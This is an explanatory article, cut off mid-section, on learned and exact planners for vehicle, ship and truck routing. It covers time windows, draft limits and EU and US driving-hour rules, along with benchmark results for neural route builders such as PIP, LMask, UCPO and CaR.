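# Learned planners in transport when a bad plan can break the law or cause an accident

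## What makes a plan infeasible, and where learned planners come in

Transport companies use software to decide which vehicle goes where, in what order and when, and which driver or crew goes with it. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-studied form of the task to 1959, when George Dantzig and John Ramser introduced the vehicle routing problem. In its basic version, a fleet leaves a depot, serves a set of customers and returns, at the lowest total cost and without overloading any vehicle. Bus companies, railways and shipping lines have similar problems. For decades people wrote the planning rules by hand. Since 2015 researchers have also trained neural networks to make the choices, and more recently they have used large language models to write either the plan itself or the code that computes it. A planner that relies on a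 model in any of these ways is called a learned planner, whether the model was trained on data or by trial and error.

Some plans from learned planners would break the law or cause an accident if followed. For example, a driver might exceed the legal hours, or a ship might arrive sitting too deep in the water for the port. Older planning software without a trained model also produces such plans.

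### One van, four customers

Suppose a van leaves its depot at 8:00 with parcels for a bakery, a clinic, a school and a pub. Unloading takes ten minutes at each stop. The table gives the driving times in minutes and the hours when each customer accepts deliveries.

| | Depot | Bakery | Clinic | School | Pub | Takes deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 10 | – | 15 | 20 | 15 | any time |
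| Clinic | 20 | 15 | – | 10 | 20 | until 9:00 |
| School | 20 | 20 | 10 | – | 15 | until 8:30 |
| Pub | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 | – | from 9:00 |

A plan is a complete set of decisions for someone to carry out, here the order of the four stops and the time of each. The objective is the quantity the planner tries to minimize, here minutes of driving. There are 24 possible orders, and the shortest is the loop bakery, clinic, school, pub, with 60 minutes of driving. This plan can't be used, because the van reaches the school at 8:55. Driving the loop in reverse is worse, because the van has to wait outside the pub until 9:00 before leaving for the school.

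The school's closing time is a hard constraint, a limit that a plan may never break. A plan is feasible if it keeps every hard constraint and infeasible if it breaks even one. Only two of the 24 orders are feasible, and both start at the school. The order school, clinic, bakery, pub takes 70 minutes of driving, and school, clinic, pub, bakery takes 75. The 75-minute plan takes about 7 per cent longer than the best known plan, and this difference is called its optimality gap.

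A soft constraint is a preference that a plan can violate in exchange for a penalty. If the landlord of the pub would like his delivery by 9:15, the dispatcher might count a later arrival as ten extra minutes of driving. The 70-minute plan gets to the pub at 9:30 and so scores 80, which makes the 75-minute plan, which gets there at 9:10, the better one. The dispatcher can't make this kind of trade at the school gate. *PlanningBench* (2026), a collection of test tasks for language models that includes delivery rounds, makes the same distinction. It treats a plan with an overloaded vehicle as infeasible and gives hard constraints precedence over soft ones when they conflict.

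Draft limits and duty-hour limits are two important hard constraints in transport. A ship's draft is how deep its hull reaches below the waterline. It grows with the load, and each port can take ships only up to a certain draft. Duty-hour limits are legal caps on how long a driver or crew member may drive or work before a break or a rest. For the European Union, *Scheduling and Routing of Truck Drivers Considering Regulations on Drivers' Working Hours* (Kleff, 2019) cites a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving and an 11-hour rest after nine.

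### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking the van's plan takes one pass along the route. Soulignac (2025), in *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, sets out the calculation. Write tᵢ for the time at which the van can start serving stop i, dᵢ for the drive from the stop before (plus the unloading there), and aᵢ and bᵢ for the customer's opening and closing times. Then

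tᵢ = max(tᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ, aᵢ),

because a van that comes early waits, and the route is feasible if tᵢ ≤ bᵢ at every stop. A thousand stops need a thousand such steps, which a computer does in an instant.

Finding a feasible route can be far harder. Four customers can be visited in only 24 orders, few enough to try one by one, but twenty customers can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion. Good methods skip most of these orders, but no known method stays fast on every case as the number of customers grows. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method. *Integrating Travel Demand and Network Modelling* (2019) credits Savelsbergh, in 1985, with showing that finding any feasible set of routes with time windows is NP-hard, even if the routes need not be the cheapest. According to *The Line Traveling Salesman and Repairman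 Problem with Collaboration* (2025), the problem remains NP-hard for a single vehicle even when every stop lies on one straight line. It becomes easy if the customers on that line have closing times but no opening times and unloading takes no time.

These results concern the worst case, and actual cases vary enormously in difficulty. Soulignac's simple method solved every classical test case with 50 or more customers in under ten seconds each, but it could not solve any of the cases with 30 or 40 customers and loose time windows from a newer collection. Narrow windows rule out most orders at once, so the number of customers alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In *On the Phase Transition of the Euclidean Travelling Salesman Problem*, Rifki and Solnon (2025) generated random cases while gradually loosening the limits. At first almost no case had a solution, and by the end almost every case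 did. It was hardest to tell whether a case had a solution in the range between. This matters for learned planners because researchers often train them on cases generated in much the same way as the easy classical ones.

Duty hours show the same pattern, and are easier to plan for one fixed route than for a whole workforce. *Truck Driver Scheduling in the United States* describes a method for placing breaks and rests under American rules once the order of stops is fixed. If each stop has one time window, the method's running time grows only with the square of the number of stops. *A Partial Duty Formulation for Crew Scheduling* (2026) proves that building duties for a whole workforce is NP-hard. It also finds that the working-time limit contributes to the difficulty, because without it a subproblem that the solver must handle repeatedly becomes easy.

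### Exact solvers, heuristics and learned planners

An exact solver is software that, given enough time, finds the best plan for its model or proves that none exists. The model is the list of decisions, limits and objective in mathematical form. A dispatcher who has proof that no plan exists can stop searching and send a second van. The method in *The Time-Dependent Traveling Salesman Problem with Loose Time Windows* (2026) gets this proof by starting from a dummy route that ends just after the latest permitted time and searching for a better one. If it can show that nothing better exists, the problem has no feasible route.

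A heuristic finds good plans quickly without proving that they are the best. One heuristic is to always drive to the nearest customer not yet served, but it would send the van to the bakery or the pub first, and either way the van would reach the school too late. Better heuristics start from a complete route and keep changing it. In *On the Use of Iterative Problem Solving for the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) let their search pass through infeasible routes by adding a penalty for lateness. The penalty is the total lateness multiplied by the sum of all the travel times in the table, so any lateness outweighs any saving in driving. For the van that sum is 310 minutes, so the 60-minute loop, which is 25 minutes late at the school, scores 60 + 25 × 310 = 7,810. The penalty pushes the search towards feasible routes, but the search may run out of time before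 it finds one, and that failure does not prove that no feasible plan exists.

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 344 learned planners and describes them as heuristics in which rules learned from data replace handmade ones. People want them mainly for speed. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, compared their trained system with LKH-3, a strong handmade heuristic, on 10,000 problems with time windows and 50 stops each. LKH-3 took seven hours. The trained system took 52 seconds, with an average gap of 0.005 per cent and an infeasibility rate (the share of problems for which a planner returns no feasible plan) of 0.00 per cent. At 100 stops, LKH-3 took 1.4 days and the trained system took 2.4 minutes. When limited to seven minutes on the 50-stop problems, LKH-3 found no feasible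 plan for nearly 12 per cent of them.

Those times are totals, and seven hours over 10,000 problems is about two and a half seconds each. A firm with one van would not notice the difference. The speed matters when a firm plans thousands of routes at once, or when a road closes and the whole fleet needs new plans. Handmade heuristics can replan too, and Nguyen and colleagues found that starting from the previous route often helped when time windows had changed, most clearly on the larger problems. The trained system also needed a long computation beforehand, on about 100 million generated problems. The advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. When Ba and colleagues tested neural planners on problems unlike their training data, many did worse than simple rules such as the nearest-customer rule.

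The two scores need to be read together because the gap covers only the problems for which the planner found a feasible plan. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, OR-Tools, a widely used optimization package that is not a learned planner, had a gap of 0.026 per cent on the 100-stop problems but failed to return a feasible plan for 97 per cent of them.

### Four places for a trained model

A trained model can build the plan step by step. At each stop, the network scores the customers still waiting and the program uses those scores to pick the next one, until none is left. The network learns either by imitating an expert solver's routes or by trial and error, with a higher reward for a shorter route. To keep the route legal, the program usually excludes any customer whose choice would immediately break a limit, which is called masking. With time windows, however, a choice that breaks no limit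 now can still make it impossible to reach a later customer on time. For example, the bakery is open at 8:10, but a van that goes there first can no longer reach the school in time.

A learned planner can also improve an existing plan by repeatedly choosing a stop to remove and where to put it back. Bi and colleagues combine this with building routes step by step. One part of their network drafts several routes, and another repairs the most promising in at most 20 changes, while earlier improvement systems made thousands.

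A third use is to guide an exact solver, which splits the problem into smaller ones and discards those that provably cannot beat the best plan so far. Xiu and colleagues describe trained models that choose which part to split next and which candidate routes to consider. If the model only sets the order of work, a bad guess slows the solver, but the solver can still prove that its final plan is the best. If the model can discard candidates permanently, that proof is no longer possible unless a later step rechecks what the model discarded.

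Language models come in at the fourth place, where they write either the plan or the solver's model in code. When asked for routes directly, they do reasonably well with a few customers, but Xiu and colleagues note that quality drops quickly as the number of customers grows and that most such methods do not formally guarantee feasibility. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of travel planning, two of Google's Gemini models scored 97.1 per cent for judging whether a trip was feasible but only around 20 per cent on most measures of the route itself. Other models were more balanced, and one, Kimi K3, did badly on both. Handing the search to conventional software helps a good deal. In *CRAFT*, Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026) had a language model translate each driver's request into four short functions, which an ordinary search program then ran on a real road map. Up to 93 per cent of the answers were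 correct, against at most 42 per cent for the strongest rival method.

### How a plan fails, and what a checker can catch

The 60-minute loop breaks a written rule. A checker, a separate program that tests a finished plan against every written constraint, will catch this in the single pass described above. It works however the plan was produced, even if the planner is a neural network that no one can interpret.

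Suppose that on market days the council closes the bakery's street to vans until 9:30, and that nobody gave the planner this rule. The 70-minute plan has the van there at 9:05, so it is infeasible even though it passes every check. Research on routing has had similar gaps. Goel observes in *Legal aspects in road transport optimization in Europe* that most of the literature dealt with capacity and time windows and left out the legal requirements on road haulage.

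Rules can now also go missing when a language model writes the solver's model. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that turn "exactly two" into "at most two", or state a limit in the mathematics and drop it from the code. Comparing the final answer with a known correct one is a weak test for this, because up to 31.1 per cent of outputs with a matching answer still misstated the problem, depending on the language model. In the van example, deleting the pub's opening time leaves the same 70-minute round as the best plan, so the omission stays hidden until a day when the opening time matters. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a test on large optimization problems, wrong or missing constraints were the largest class of error in programs by Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1 per cent, while ordinary programming errors came first for the newer Claude Fable 5. A checker catches a dropped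 rule if a person wrote that rule into it independently, but not if the checker has the same omission.

Writing a rule down can also go wrong, most of all when the rule is a law. In *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, Müller and Joosten (2023) studied how to test truck drivers' records by computer against the EU's driving-time regulation. They point out that legal language is ambiguous and that whoever turns it into code has to choose a reading. The checker then enforces that reading even if it is wrong.

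The last kind of failure comes from a wrong input, a false number that makes an infeasible plan look feasible even when every rule is correct. Suppose the planner's data give 20 minutes for the drive from the depot to the school, but in the morning rush it takes 35. The van arrives at 8:35, after the gate has shut. A checker that uses the same number will repeat the planner's mistake. To catch it, the checker needs a second source, such as the times that last week's vans actually took. Even official records can mislead. The EU regulation prescribes universal time, but Müller and Joosten report that no tachograph, the device that logs a truck driver's hours, records in it.

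## Routes between ports with draft limits: neural route builders tested on a hard constraint

A ship that collects cargo along the way sits lower in the water after each port, so a port with shallow water has to come early in the route. Researchers use this problem to test neural networks that build routes one stop at a time. As with the van's trip to the bakery, a choice that breaks no limit now can make a later stop impossible.

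In the standard version, one ship leaves a starting port, visits every other port once and returns, over the shortest possible distance. At port i it takes on δᵢ units of cargo. The port admits a ship with at most dᵢ units on board, counting the cargo loaded there. If the ship visits the ports in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, the route is feasible if

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δᵢ ≤ dᵢ at every port i.

The model therefore expresses the draft limit in units of cargo and not in metres of water.

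In *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on 10,000 generated problems of each type. The same group later built the draft-and-repair system described in the previous section. They scattered 50 or 100 ports at random over a square and gave each port one unit of cargo. In the hard setting, 90 per cent of the ports got a random limit between one unit and the full load, and the others could take the ship fully loaded. In the medium setting, 75 per cent got a limit. Because each port has one unit, a limit sets the latest position a port can have in the route, so a port with a limit of 17 has to be among the first 17 calls. A check during generation guarantees that every problem has a feasible route, so any failure is due to the method.

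### How the network picks the next port

Most of the systems tested on this problem build on POMO, a route-building network from 2020. POMO first turns the data for each port (its position, cargo and limit) into a list of numbers. At each step it combines these lists with the ship's current port and load, and computes a score uⱼ for each port j. The program turns the scores into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ),

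where the sum runs over the ports the ship may still choose. Masking takes a port out of this sum and sets its probability to zero, however high its score. The program then takes the most probable port or draws one at random, updates the load and repeats the step.

During training, the network builds many routes for each generated problem, and the training program makes routes shorter than that problem's average more likely and longer ones less likely. During testing, the network gets eight versions of each map, made by rotating and mirroring it. These changes don't change the distances but do affect the scores, so the network can produce eight different routes for one problem. The program keeps the shortest feasible one.

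### A dead end with three ports

Suppose that an empty ship has to load at three ports.

| Port | Cargo to load | Largest load allowed |
|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 9 |
| X | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 6 |

If the ship goes to V first, it has 3 units on board, well within the limit. It can then go to X or Y and leave with 6 units, which both ports allow. But at the last port it would have 9 units on board, and the limit there is 6. Only the orders X, Y, V and Y, X, V work, with loads of 3, 6 and 9.

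Ordinary masking checks only the port that the ship would enter next, so it permits V. A one-step look-ahead also checks whether each remaining port could be the next call after V. X and Y each could, so the look-ahead permits V too, even though the ship can't serve both after V. It does catch simpler mistakes. If X had a limit of 3, a ship coming from V would be too heavy for it, and the look-ahead would exclude V.

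A perfect mask would have to check, at every step and for every candidate port, whether the remaining ports can still be visited in some legal order. With time windows this check is NP-hard, because deciding whether a van at a given place and hour can still reach every remaining customer on time amounts to deciding whether a feasible route exists. A dead end matters less with several vehicles, because another van can leave the depot at the start of the day and serve the customers left over, but when there is only one ship, no other can take the remaining ports.

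### Penalties and look-ahead

The simplest remedy is to let the network build illegal routes and make them expensive during training. Bi and colleagues used this cost in 2024:

cost = length + λ × (total excess load) + (number of ports over their limit).

The route V, X, Y exceeds one limit by 3 units, so with λ = 1 the penalty adds 4 to its length. *EGAM* (2026), a newer network, uses the same two penalty terms and masks only ports the ship has already visited.

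Bi and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 as a compromise, because raising it led the network to produce fewer infeasible routes but also made its routes longer. The penalty in the previous section was large enough to outweigh any saving in distance, but this one may not be. A penalty also gives weak guidance when feasible routes are rare, because the network hardly ever produces one to learn from.

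Their main proposal, Proactive Infeasibility Prevention (PIP), adds the one-step look-ahead to the penalty. For each candidate port, the program calculates the ship's load after a call there and tests whether each remaining port could be the next call. If any of them could not, the program masks the candidate. Every such exclusion is correct, because the load only grows, so a port that is out of reach stays out of reach. The dead end at V shows that a port can pass the test and still be a mistake. With 100 ports, the first choice alone takes nearly 10,000 of these tests.

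Looking more than one step ahead takes much longer and gains little. On hard problems with time windows and 100 stops, PIP without look-ahead failed on every problem. One step of look-ahead cut the infeasibility rate to 16.27 per cent. A second step cut it to 12.88 per cent but raised the time for all 10,000 problems from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

A variant called PIP-D speeds up training by adding a second output part to the network, which learns to predict which ports the look-ahead would exclude. For most of the training, its predictions replace the look-ahead calculation. On 100 stops, this made training 5.8 times as fast. In the hardest problems, one answer (exclude or permit) was up to 20 times as common as the other. Without a correction for this imbalance, the second part got every case of the rarer answer wrong on several data sets, and the route builder then found no feasible routes.

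Both versions of PIP build a route in one pass and can't undo a choice. *LMask* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets the builder step back. In the three-port example, the look-ahead permits V, but once the ship is at V, the look-ahead excludes both X and Y. No permitted port is left, so the program returns to the start, rules out V and chooses X or Y. Li and colleagues prove that with unlimited steps back this procedure always finds a feasible route if one exists. That could take far too long, so in practice they cap the number of steps back. If the builder reaches the cap and has no permitted port left, it finishes the route with any unvisited ports, even if this breaks the draft limits.

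### Learning from ranked routes and from repairs

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, changed how the network learns and left its structure alone. The network builds a batch of routes for one problem, and the program ranks them. Legal routes come before illegal ones. Among legal routes the shorter is better, and among illegal routes the one with the lower sum of length and penalty is better. Training then compares pairs of routes. If π(r) is the probability that the network builds route r, the loss for a pair is

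−log σ(β × [log π(better) − log π(worse)]), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is small when the network strongly favours the better route and large when it favours the worse one. The factor β is the cost of the worse route divided by the cost of the better one, so the worse a route is by comparison, the harder training pushes the network away from it.

Which routes are paired depends on what the network has produced. While every route in the batch is illegal, training raises the probability of the least bad one relative to the others. Once a legal route appears, training raises the probability of the best legal route relative to every other route in the batch. If X, Y, V is the shorter of the two legal orders, its probability rises relative to the other five orders. Comparing illegal routes matters early in training. When Fang and colleagues left out this comparison and trained a network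 from scratch on time-window problems with 50 stops, the network never learned to produce a feasible route.

The method can also improve an already trained network. Fang and colleagues trained the published versions of POMO, PIP and PIP-D further, for 1 to 5 per cent as long as the original training. The penalty weight mattered little. On time-window problems, varying it from 0.5 to 2 changed the infeasibility rate by at most 0.54 percentage points.

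Construct-and-Refine (CaR), which Bi and colleagues published in 2026, trains a part that drafts routes together with a part that repairs them. When repairs improve a draft, the drafting part learns to imitate the repaired route. The drafting part is also rewarded for producing varied drafts, so that the repairs have different routes to start from.

On hard time-window problems with 50 stops, this joint training left 0.00 per cent without a feasible route. Attaching the same kind of short repair to an already trained PIP network left 2.59 per cent without one, which is hardly better than PIP alone.

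### Results on 100 ports

The table gives the results for the hard setting with 100 ports. An infeasible plan is a single route that breaks a draft limit, and an infeasible problem is one for which every route built breaks a limit. The gaps are relative to LKH-3, the handmade heuristic from the previous section.

| Method | Infeasible plans (%) | Infeasible problems (%) | Gap (%) | Time for 10,000 problems | Tested by |
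|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO with penalties only | 99.98 | 99.85 | 15.87 | 18 seconds | Bi and colleagues |
| PIP | 28.55 | 20.66 | 12.67 | 31 seconds | Bi and colleagues |
| PIP-D | 12.84 | 7.91 | 12.32 | 31 seconds | Bi and colleagues |
| LMask | 0.80 | 0.26 | 4.34 | 15 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| UCPO, starting from PIP | – | 0.04 | 8.22 | – | Fang and colleagues |
| UCPO, starting from PIP-D | – | 0.01 | 8.30 | – | Fang and colleagues |
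| UCPO, trained from scratch | – | 0.01 | 8.06 | – | Fang and colleagues |
| LKH-3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.2 days | Bi and colleagues |

The neural networks ran on a graphics processor, which handles many problems at once. LKH-3 ran on 16 ordinary processor cores and took 1.2 days, or about ten seconds per problem. In experiments by Li and colleagues on different machines, LKH-3 took 15.8 hours for the same task. PIP and PIP-D did slightly worse there than in the original paper, failing on 21.65 and 8.43 per cent of problems.

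PIP produced eight plans per problem. Of all its plans, 28.55 per cent were infeasible, and on 20.66 per cent of problems all eight were. If each plan had failed independently with the same probability, all eight would have failed on only about 0.004 per cent of problems, so the network fails repeatedly on particular problems. More attempts by the same network therefore help only a little. On hard time-window problems with 100 stops, raising the number of plans from 8 to 24 cut PIP's infeasibility rate from 16.27 to 11.75 per cent and tripled the running time.

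For the UCPO results, Fang and colleagues drew as many plans as there were ports for each of the eight versions of the map, or 800 plans per problem. The rates they list for PIP and PIP-D are identical to the ones from 2024, which came from eight plans. Some of the drop from 20.66 to 0.04 per cent may therefore come from the extra attempts, but probably not most of it, given how little PIP gained from more plans.

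The gaps for UCPO also come from a different calculation. Bi and colleagues compared each route with LKH-3's route for the same problem. The figures from Fang and colleagues match a comparison of two averages, the network's over the problems it solved and LKH-3's over all 10,000. The network that had only penalties shows how misleading this can be. It solved 15 of the 10,000 problems, with routes 15.87 per cent longer than LKH-3's for the same problems. The average length of those routes was only 1.21 per cent above LKH-3's average for the whole set, because the 15 problems happened to have short solutions. PIP's gap is 12.67 per cent by the first method and 7.73 per cent by the second. The UCPO version of PIP solved nearly every problem, so its gap of 8.22 per cent should be compared with 12.67. On that reading, the extra training made the routes shorter and more often legal.

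CaR is not in the table because its draft-limit test covered only 50 ports. In the hard setting, it took 53 seconds and left 0.26 per cent of problems unsolved, with a gap of 2.19 per cent. PIP took about as long and left 1.86 per cent unsolved. LMask took six seconds and left 0.04 per cent unsolved, but its routes were slightly longer than CaR's, with a gap of 2.52 per cent.

### Sorting the ports by limit

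A much simpler way to get a feasible route is to visit the ports in order from the lowest draft limit to the highest. If any feasible order exists, this one is feasible.

The proof starts from any feasible route with two neighbouring calls in the wrong order, first A and then B, where A has the higher limit. If L is the load before both calls, the load after them, L + δ_A + δ_B, is at most d_B because the route is feasible. After the two calls are swapped, the ship leaves B with L + δ_B, which is less than before, so B's limit holds. It leaves A with L + δ_A + δ_B, which is at most d_B and therefore below d_A, so A's limit holds too. The load at every other port stays the same, so repeating such swaps sorts the whole route without breaking a limit.

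The sorting rule, one of the simple baselines in the 2024 tests, had an infeasibility rate of 0.00 per cent in every draft-limit setting and took 25 seconds for the 10,000 hard problems with 100 ports. However, its routes were 156 per cent longer than LKH-3's. The draft limits in these problems are unrelated to the ports' locations, so a ship that visits ports in order of their limits crosses the square at random. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.52 apart on average, so a hundred such legs total about 52, close to the sorted routes' average length of 52.17. OR-Tools, the optimization package from the previous section, found no feasible route for any of the problems, even though Bi and colleagues tried every starting strategy in its documentation.

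*UCPO* (2025), the extended version of the paper by Fang and colleagues, describes the problem with a ship that leaves full and unloads on the way. The rule also works here. An unloading route is a loading route in reverse, so the ship should visit the ports in order from the highest draft limit to the lowest.

A perfect mask for draft limits follows directly. For each candidate port, the program adds that port's cargo to the load, sorts the remaining ports by limit and checks whether the sorted route is legal. If it isn't, no other order is legal either, so the program masks the candidate. In the three-port example, this excludes V at once, because X and Y would follow with loads of 6 and 9. A network with this mask would never build an infeasible route on these problems, regardless of its training. PIP, UCPO, CaR and LMask do not use it. A planner could also start from the sorted route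 and accept only changes that shorten it and keep every limit, so it would always have a legal route.

The infeasibility rates in the table thus show how well general methods cope without being given the shortcut, not that draft limits are hard to satisfy. Time windows have no such shortcut. The swap works for draft limits because the ship takes on the same cargo in either order, but changing the order of stops changes the driving time between them. A rule that always goes to the customer whose window closes soonest failed on 93.38 per cent of the hard time-window problems with 100 stops. The case for systems like PIP and CaR therefore rests mainly on constraints like time windows.

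### Limits tighter than in training

The problems given to a trained network may also differ from its training data. Bi and colleagues tested this in 2026 with time windows. To generate a hard problem, they put the stops in a random order, calculated when a van following that order would reach each one, and placed a window around that time. For 100 stops, the windows in the 2024 data averaged 50 units long on a map 100 units wide, and those in the newer data were twice as long.

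A PIP network trained on the narrow windows failed on 4.62 per cent of the narrow-window test problems. An otherwise identical network trained on the wide windows failed on 31.37 per cent of the same problems. The routes that the second network did find were only 0.03 per cent longer than LKH-3's, so their length did not reveal the high failure rate.

CaR, trained on wide windows, failed on 3.52 per cent of the narrow-window problems, a lower rate than PIP's after training on narrow windows. This was still much higher than CaR's failure rate of 0.02 per cent on wide windows. Part of the increase may be due to narrow windows being harder for any method, rather than to CaR's unfamiliarity with them.

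Li and colleagues found a similar weakness on a set of time-window problems published in 1995. PIP failed on 45 per cent of the problems with 40 stops and PIP-D on 25 per cent. With 80 stops, PIP failed on two of the nine problems and PIP-D on six. LMask solved all of them. These sets are too small for a precise ranking, but they show that PIP-D's lead on the generated problems did not carry over reliably. Conditions often change after training, as when a port lowers its limit because its channel has silted up, or a shop shortens its delivery hours. The same network would then produce more infeasible plans, and a firm would see them only if it checked.

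### LKH-3 under a time limit

Given enough time, LKH-3 solves nearly every problem in these tests, so a firm could use it on the problems where a network fails, if it has the time. Bi and colleagues (2024) limited LKH-3 to 0.9 seconds per problem, about what PIP needs when it handles one problem at a time. On hard time-window problems with 100 stops, LKH-3 then failed on 97.28 per cent, compared with 16.27 per cent for PIP and 6.48 per cent for PIP-D. With its usual limit of about three minutes per problem, LKH-3 failed on 0.07 per cent. Bi and colleagues did not run the 0.9-second test on problems with draft limits.

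On easier problems, the heuristic LKH-3 still does better even at that speed. With medium time windows, it solved every problem, taking 0.9 seconds on each, and its routes were about 3 per cent shorter than PIP's. The neural networks are therefore most useful when the limits are tight and there is little time to compute a route.

The two approaches also combine well. With about five seconds per hard problem, LKH-3 on its own failed on 53.11 per cent of them. When it started from PIP-D's routes, it failed on 0.21 per cent in the same time, and its routes were slightly shorter than PIP-D's. The network's routes don't have to be legal, because LKH-3 can repair the ones that aren't.

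### What the model leaves out

A route that passes every check in these experiments keeps the loads within the given draft limits. Whether a real ship would clear the bottom depends on several things the model does not include.

Tides can make a port's draft limit depend on the hour of arrival. The depth of water in many ports changes by metres within hours, so a loaded ship may be able to enter only around high water. The problem then has time windows, and swapping two ports would change the arrival times as well as the loads. The sorting rule would no longer guarantee a feasible route, and a perfect mask would again be as hard to compute as the plan itself.

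A ship also floats lower in fresh water than in the sea, because it has to push aside about 2.5 per cent more water by volume to support the same weight. A ship with a draft of 12 metres at sea would sit roughly 25 to 30 centimetres deeper in a river port. A moving ship also sits deeper than one at rest, because the water speeds up as it passes the hull and its pressure falls. This effect, called squat, grows with speed and is strongest in shallow, narrow channels. The real depth can also differ from the charted depth, which contributed to the grounding of the container ship CMA CGM Libra.

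Real ships also often load and unload at the same call, so the load can fall as well as rise. A port that a ship is too heavily loaded to enter now may become accessible after it unloads cargo elsewhere. PIP's look-ahead would then wrongly exclude some routes, and the swap argument would fail.

A planner can allow for density and squat by lowering each port's limit by a fixed margin. The ship then carries less cargo on every voyage, even when it would have had enough water without the margin. A fixed margin for the tide would have to assume low water, which would close some ports to ships that enter them every day at high tide.

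## Truck routes under legal driving hours: a learned shortcut inside an exact method

A truck driver's hours build up along a route, but a long enough break resets part of the count to zero, so a planner has to decide when the driver stops as well as where the truck goes. Exact methods can make both decisions together, but they often take a long time to run. In 2026, researchers at the University of Nottingham Ningbo China published a method that uses a trained model to cut that time to seconds.

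### The limits in law

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets most of the driving-time limits for European trucks. Drivers may drive for up to nine hours between two daily rests, or ten hours twice a week. They may drive up to 56 hours in a week and 90 in any two consecutive weeks. After four and a half hours of driving they must take a 45-minute break. They can split the break, but the first part must last at least 15 minutes and the second at least 30. According to the preamble, earlier rules had let drivers arrange their breaks so that they drove for too long without a full one.

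Because of the fortnightly limit, a week's plan that is legal on its own can be illegal for a particular driver. A driver who has just worked four nine-hour days and two ten-hour days, 56 hours of driving in total, can drive only 34 hours the next week, so the planner needs last week's record as well as this week's orders.

The European Union's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002) limits total working time, including loading, cleaning and paperwork. Drivers may work up to 48 hours a week on average and up to 60 in a single week. They may not work for more than six hours in a row without a break. They must take at least 30 minutes of breaks on a day with six to nine hours of work, and at least 45 on a longer day.

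Amendments in 2020 added rules about where drivers rest. According to the European Commission's *Driving & rest times*, drivers may not spend their regular weekly rest of 45 hours in the cab, and employers must organize the work so that drivers can return home or to their base at least every four weeks. A plan that meets the limits on hours can therefore still be illegal if the driver would have to take the long rest in the cab at a motorway car park. Since 1 July 2026, according to the European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*, the rules have also applied to vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes that carry goods for payment across borders or within another member state.

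In the United States, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the limits. The table compares the European rules with those in FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* for drivers who carry goods.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driving between daily rests | 9 hours, or 10 hours twice a week | 11 hours |
| Break | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving |
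| What counts as a break | Time without driving or other work | Any time without driving, including unloading |
| Daily rest | 11 hours, or 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests | 10 hours |
| Length of the working day | The driver must finish the next daily rest within 24 hours of the last one | No driving after the 14th hour |
| Longer periods | 56 hours of driving in a week, 90 in two weeks | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 |

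Until FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) relaxed the American break rule, drivers had to take the break after eight hours on duty, whether or not they had spent those hours driving.

### Why adding up the hours is not enough

Suppose a truck can leave its depot at 06:00 at the earliest. The driver takes three hours to reach a builder's yard, spends 30 minutes unloading and then drives two hours to a factory that accepts deliveries until 12:00. The drive home takes four hours. The day's driving totals nine hours, the legal limit, and adding up the driving and unloading times gives an arrival at the factory at 11:30.

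The addition leaves out the break that European rules require. Unloading counts as work, not as a break, so the driver leaves the yard at 09:30 with three hours of driving already counted toward the four-and-a-half-hour limit. The driver reaches that limit at 11:00, half an hour from the factory, has to stop until 11:45, and arrives at 12:15, after the factory has closed. Splitting the break doesn't help, because the two parts also add up to 45 minutes. Under the American rules, the same trip is legal and the truck arrives at 11:30.

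Moving the break does help if the yard's own staff unload the truck, because the driver can rest during that time. Staying for 45 minutes instead of 30 resets the driving-time count, so the driver leaves at 09:45 and reaches the factory at 11:45, half an hour earlier despite the longer stop. If the driver rests only for the 30 minutes of unloading, that counts as the first part of a split break. The second part must last at least 30 minutes, so the truck arrives at 12:00 with no time to spare.

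A checker therefore has to track several counts along the route, including driving time since the last full break, driving time since the last daily rest, working time since the last break, and the time since the last daily rest ended. A 45-minute break resets the first and third but not the other two.

The two European texts also need separate tests. A driver who drives for two hours, unloads for two and then drives for another two and a quarter needs no break under the Regulation, because the driving time is less than four and a half hours. But the driver has worked for six and a quarter hours, which breaks the Directive's six-hour limit. *A Dynamic Programming Heuristic* notes that a 2009 study by Asvin Goel covered a set of basic rules from the Regulation and ignored the Directive. *Scheduling Long Distance Transport Operations under Labor Regulations* (2026) plans with a simplified version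 of Spanish law in which a vehicle may drive for more than nine hours a day if it takes a break. The Regulation does not allow extra driving in exchange for a break. Neither example involves a trained model.

Placing breaks well also saves money. *Routing and driver break scheduling with working and driving regulations* (2025), also from Nottingham Ningbo, describes a method that inserts breaks into any one-day route under the European rules on both working and driving time. Compared with a standard way of complying, the method cut the distance driven by 6.1 per cent and drivers' duty time by 1.7 per cent.

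### Column generation

Column generation is a way to plan routes for a whole fleet without listing every possible one. A master problem chooses among complete routes, and a subproblem generates new ones. The name comes from the table of numbers that represents the master problem, where each column is a route.

The master problem for a fleet is to minimize

Σ cᵣxᵣ, subject to Σ aᵢᵣxᵣ = 1 for every customer i.

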